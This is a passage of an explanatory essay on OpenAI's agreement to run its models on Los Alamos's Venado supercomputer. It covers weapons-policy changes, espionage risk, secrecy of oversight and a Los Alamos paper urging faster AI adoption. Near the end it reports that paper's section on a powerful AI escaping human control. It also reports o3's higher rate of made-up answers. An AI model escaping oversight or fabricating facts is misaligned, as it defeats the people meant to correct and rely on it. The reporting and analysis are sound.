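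In July 2026, OpenAI published its principles for national security partnerships, which explain more fully how it judges such work. They describe a set process in which each decision becomes a precedent for later ones, as in case law. The company plans to share the precedents internally, as far as secrecy allows. It also concedes that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, which presumably include Venado. OpenAI says the principles apply to existing partnerships as well as new ones, so they should cover the Venado agreement, although they do not mention nuclear weapons.

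### Who objected

Early criticism came mostly from press commentary and was fairly mild. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* called the inclusion of nuclear weapons work "perhaps" controversial. IFLScience compared the news to *Terminator 3* but told readers not to worry.

Organized critics seem to have paid little attention to the agreement. There appears to be no public statement on it from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, or from Nuclear Watch New Mexico and the Los Alamos Study Group, which monitor the laboratory. Vox cites unnamed critics of Los Alamos, who object to the share of its budget that goes to weapons and to the environmental harm from its expansion. The protesters who brought mock killer robots to the Capitol in March 2026 were objecting to OpenAI's separate contract with the Pentagon.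 Much of the criticism below is therefore about military AI in general, and some of it doesn't apply well to Venado.

### Commercial AI in a weapons program

Reporters covering the agreement were uneasy that a company known for a chatbot was joining nuclear weapons work at all. The usual reply is that neither side announced any role for the models in launch decisions. OpenAI's 2026 principles also rule out systems that remove human judgment over the use of force. However, they do not exclude offensive military operations, and they allow some uses in choosing targets, subject to closer review.

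The reply that the models aren't used for nuclear command and control holds for Venado, as far as outsiders can tell. But Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writes in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that Sandia researchers are developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control. Wentz lists this work separately from OpenAI's models on Venado and does not identify the AI involved. Still, Sandia shares Venado, and a published rule against using the models there for command and control would be more reassuring than the lack of any announcement of such use.

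The reply also does not address the objection to helping maintain nuclear weapons at all. Los Alamos staff answered that objection by appealing to deterrence, arguing that as long as the country has nuclear weapons, they should work. "We build them not to do something stupid," Bob Webster told Vox. This is a reasonable case for stockpile stewardship, but the laboratories did that work for decades without a commercial language model, so the argument does not show that they need one.

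Staff were also calm about AI itself. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said he had no "p(doom)", Silicon Valley shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe. He did not think most of his colleagues had one either, and added, "We don't talk about it." Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to help run the particle accelerator, called it "just more math". Others compared people who fear an AI catastrophe to the Manhattan Project scientists who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The comparison is less dismissive than it sounds, because those scientists took the worry seriously enough to do the calculations before testing the bomb.

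These people's calm makes sense for the tool they have, because a model that answers typed questions on an isolated computer cannot launch anything. Their calm is weaker evidence about the risks of more capable systems, or of staff coming to trust the answers too much.

### Confident mistakes

A language model can give a false answer as fluently as a true one. OpenAI tested o3 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and reported the results in the system card, the safety report it published with the model in April 2025. o3 gave false information on 33% of the questions, compared with 16% for the older o1. It also answered more of them correctly, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

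On a test of questions about people, the model that OpenAI delivered to Los Alamos was about twice as likely as o1 to make something up. Venado's users also cannot have the model check its facts on the web. But the test is a poor guide to mistakes in physics or code, and the laboratories have not published the model's error rate on their own problems.

No outside critic seems to have questioned the models' reliability on Venado in particular. The concern comes from the users, such as the Los Alamos scientist who still worried about reliability after the AI Jam. They answer that experts check the output, which is a good reply. In the o1-preview study, an expert ran the model's code and found that a supposedly perfect method failed every time.

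Human review can become less effective over time, though. OpenAI warns that reviewers may defer to a system's output, lack the time to assess it or be unable to understand it. Gary Grider's remark that staff became dependent on the model so quickly makes this more worrying. The effect on training is also a concern because, as Vox points out, junior researchers have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that AI now does faster. Grider, a career programmer, hoped "we can get out of the code business". Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the National Security AI Office, said the laboratory needs "to be intentional about how we train the next generation of scientists".

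Today's senior staff learned to write simulation code by hand and can probably spot a bad answer. It is less clear who will do that in twenty years, when the warheads will be older and the people who remember nuclear testing will have retired.

### OpenAI's rules on weapons

OpenAI's usage policies prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, when the company removed the military ban (The Intercept, 2024). The new version still prohibited using the service to harm people, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, according to Verdict.

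That was probably still the wording when OpenAI announced the Venado agreement a year later. OpenAI revised the policies on 29 January 2025, the day before the announcement, but the list of changes in its *Usage policies* (2026) says only that the revision clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws", which does not sound like the removal of a weapons rule. If the wording was unchanged, OpenAI had a public rule against developing weapons when it agreed to support laboratories that design nuclear warheads.

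The version in force since 20 November 2026 appears stricter. It prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives. It also forbids national security uses "without our review and approval", a condition already in the October 2025 version. But the current policy also lets OpenAI grant exceptions to chosen partners case by case.

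Criticism of these changes has been general. In January 2024, a year before the Venado agreement, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, objected to the timing of the removal, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza. OpenAI said at the time that it wanted to "provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions" about national security work, Verdict reported.

OpenAI could defend the Venado agreement more specifically by pointing out that its usage policies are standard terms for customers in general, which it can waive in a signed agreement. The promised review of use cases may be how it does so. One could also argue that stewardship maintains weapons rather than developing them.

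This argument works well enough for research on how plutonium ages, but not for Mike Lang's idea of a new high explosive, which would be weapons development in any ordinary sense. OpenAI may well have been entitled to make an exception to its rules, but it did not tell the public in January 2025 that it was making one. Anyone who read the rules that week would have thought they banned weapons work.

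### Theft and espionage

Wentz's essay for CSIS contains the most developed security argument, though it covers partnerships between AI companies and the national laboratories in general and uses Venado as one example. Wentz starts with what each side has that a foreign government would want. The companies have unreleased model weights and training data, and stealing them could help a rival that lacks American computing power catch up. The laboratories have decades of scientific records, and supercomputers that can produce new data by simulation. AI companies are running short of good training data, which draws them to these partnerships and also makes the combined material a more attractive target for theft.

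Classified weapons systems stay on isolated networks. Wentz notes that these networks are not immune to attack, but worries more about the less restricted systems around them, where people prepare data, train models and use cloud software. An intruder looking for commercial AI secrets there might also learn about nuclear work. As the laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to target partners with weaker security. The government's proposed American Science Cloud, which would share laboratory data with universities and companies, could give attackers more ways in. Wentz cites the example of Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

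The escalation risk comes from the same mixing of commercial and nuclear work. Hackers might want only a company's AI secrets, but if the victim's government found the hackers in a system connected with nuclear weapons, it might mistake the theft for preparation for an attack and retaliate much more harshly than it would over ordinary industrial espionage. Wentz adds that the threat of such retaliation could also deter some attackers, because getting caught would be more dangerous.

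Wentz grants that AI could help find faults in the nuclear stockpile before they become serious and detect intrusions as they happen, and calls the partnerships central to keeping America's technological edge. As safeguards, Wentz recommends that Congress renew the law under which companies and agencies share information on cyber threats, that the government designate leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, and that the most sensitive data stay inside the laboratories.

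Venado already meets that last condition, and much of the argument applies less to it than to the Science Cloud. The agreement created one more copy of o3's weights to guard. But OpenAI had to keep copies on its own servers anyway to serve its customers, and o3 is no longer its best model, so a thief would have better targets elsewhere. A version trained further on weapons data would be far more valuable to a thief, though there is no public sign that one exists.

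The agreement changes the escalation risk more at OpenAI than at Los Alamos, where any government would treat a break-in at Venado as nuclear espionage whether or not OpenAI's model was on the machine. Some OpenAI employees now have clearances and may know how a weapons laboratory uses the company's models. This gives foreign spies a new reason to target them and makes an attack on the company a little easier to mistake for an attack on the nuclear complex. Wentz gives no example of such a mistake, and the risk is probably small, but ordinary network isolation does not remove it.

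### Secrecy and self-review

Outsiders cannot inspect the work on Venado, and the contract is unpublished. The only safety review announced in January 2025 involves OpenAI, which supplied the model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has criticized Pentagon contracts on similar grounds. She argues that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and a "subversion of democratic processes" when lives depend on the result. Khlaaf was a senior safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the AI Now Institute.

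A dispute over OpenAI's Pentagon work shows that even a contract's contents can be hard to establish. In early 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks and published three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept (2026) replied that readers should not "expect any proof".

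Six months later the same outlet, The Intercept, obtained some of the paperwork through a lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the clause and that the final contract did not include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the released files was labeled a draft. When Biddle's article appeared in September 2026, it was still unsettled whether the document was the signed version.

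OpenAI trains its public models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons, and a laboratory that designs such weapons would run into those refusals constantly. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has disclosed whether the laboratory received a version that refuses less. OpenAI has published a list of limits for the Pentagon, but no similar list for Venado.

The best reply is that work kept secret from the public can still be overseen. A weapons laboratory cannot publish its questions about warheads, but Congress and government inspectors can examine classified programs. OpenAI argues similarly that government bodies already have the authority to supervise national security work. The company does not want to be the overseer, and under its principles, it should not deploy powerful AI where no one suitable can meaningfully oversee its use.

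OpenAI admits that oversight becomes nearly impossible when small teams with "paper-era methods" have to review systems working at machine speed. There is no public sign that an inspector or a congressional committee has examined the use of its models on Venado, though one may have done so in secret.

The conflict of interest is real but perhaps less serious than it looks. OpenAI's researchers know the model's weaknesses better than most people, so it would be foolish not to consult them. Los Alamos also has its own AI specialists as a check, and they published their failures with o1-preview alongside their successes. The harder problem is that OpenAI and Los Alamos both want the project to succeed. They could easily answer part of the objection by publishing how many uses OpenAI has reviewed and how many it has refused, which would probably reveal no weapons secrets.

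The fullest independent account of the project so far is the Vox article, which is based on one visit and interviews with laboratory staff. The article discloses that Vox's parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI and states that its reporting remains independent.

### The case for moving faster

Some people at Los Alamos think the greater danger is that the laboratories will adopt AI too slowly. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that America's planned defenses cannot keep the country safe on their own, because the government designed them before capable AI existed. The National Security AI Office, which Pruet once directed, helped fund the paper.

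The paper's argument is mainly about speed. A new class of submarine or missile takes decades to plan and build, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. Planners could accept this while science moved at a fairly steady pace. The paper uses the prediction of protein shapes as an example of a break in that pace. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program has already reached. If a similar jump came in finding submarines or breaking codes, a weapon could be obsolete before it was finished.

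AI also makes it cheaper to test long-shot ideas. Generous and colleagues give the example of half a dozen mathematicians looking for a new way to break a code, who might spend about a million dollars on a single idea. AI agents, they estimate, could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most would be worthless, but that does not matter if a computer can check each one cheaply. A rival could already be doing this, and the laboratories would not know what was possible without trying it themselves. The paper therefore calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and a large computing center, an "AI Factory for Defense Science".

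The paper also devotes a section to a powerful AI outside human control, a possibility that Fairchild said his colleagues do not discuss. Such an AI might be impossible to deter because it would not respond to threats as a government does. Generous and colleagues recommend studying these systems on an isolated machine and preparing teams to respond if one escapes. They thank both Fairchild and Lang for helpful discussions, which suggests that the subject is more familiar to the office than the Vox interviews implied, though it does not mean that either agrees with the section.

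The general point about speed is persuasive. Some of the supporting claims are guesses, such as the suggestion that adversaries are using AI, or soon will be, to produce and test tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week. The people who wrote the paper also have an interest in its conclusion, since their laboratory would receive much of the new investment.

The paper only partly supports the Venado agreement. Its case is strongest for studying new threats and for problems whose answers are easy to check, and predicting how a warhead ages fits neither description. Three months after o3 began running on Venado, Generous and colleagues still wrote that there was "little ability" to use the most powerful models for a broad range of important defense needs, so they evidently did not think one installation had solved the problem.

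Their remedies would also go well beyond maintaining old warheads. They suggest that the United States ensure it can always retaliate by preparing many different means of attack, including options it has developed but chosen not to deploy, and by using AI to find more. They concede that this could set off a destabilizing arms race. Readers uneasy about commercial AI in a weapons laboratory will find more to worry about in that proposal than in anything OpenAI or Los Alamos has announced for Venado.
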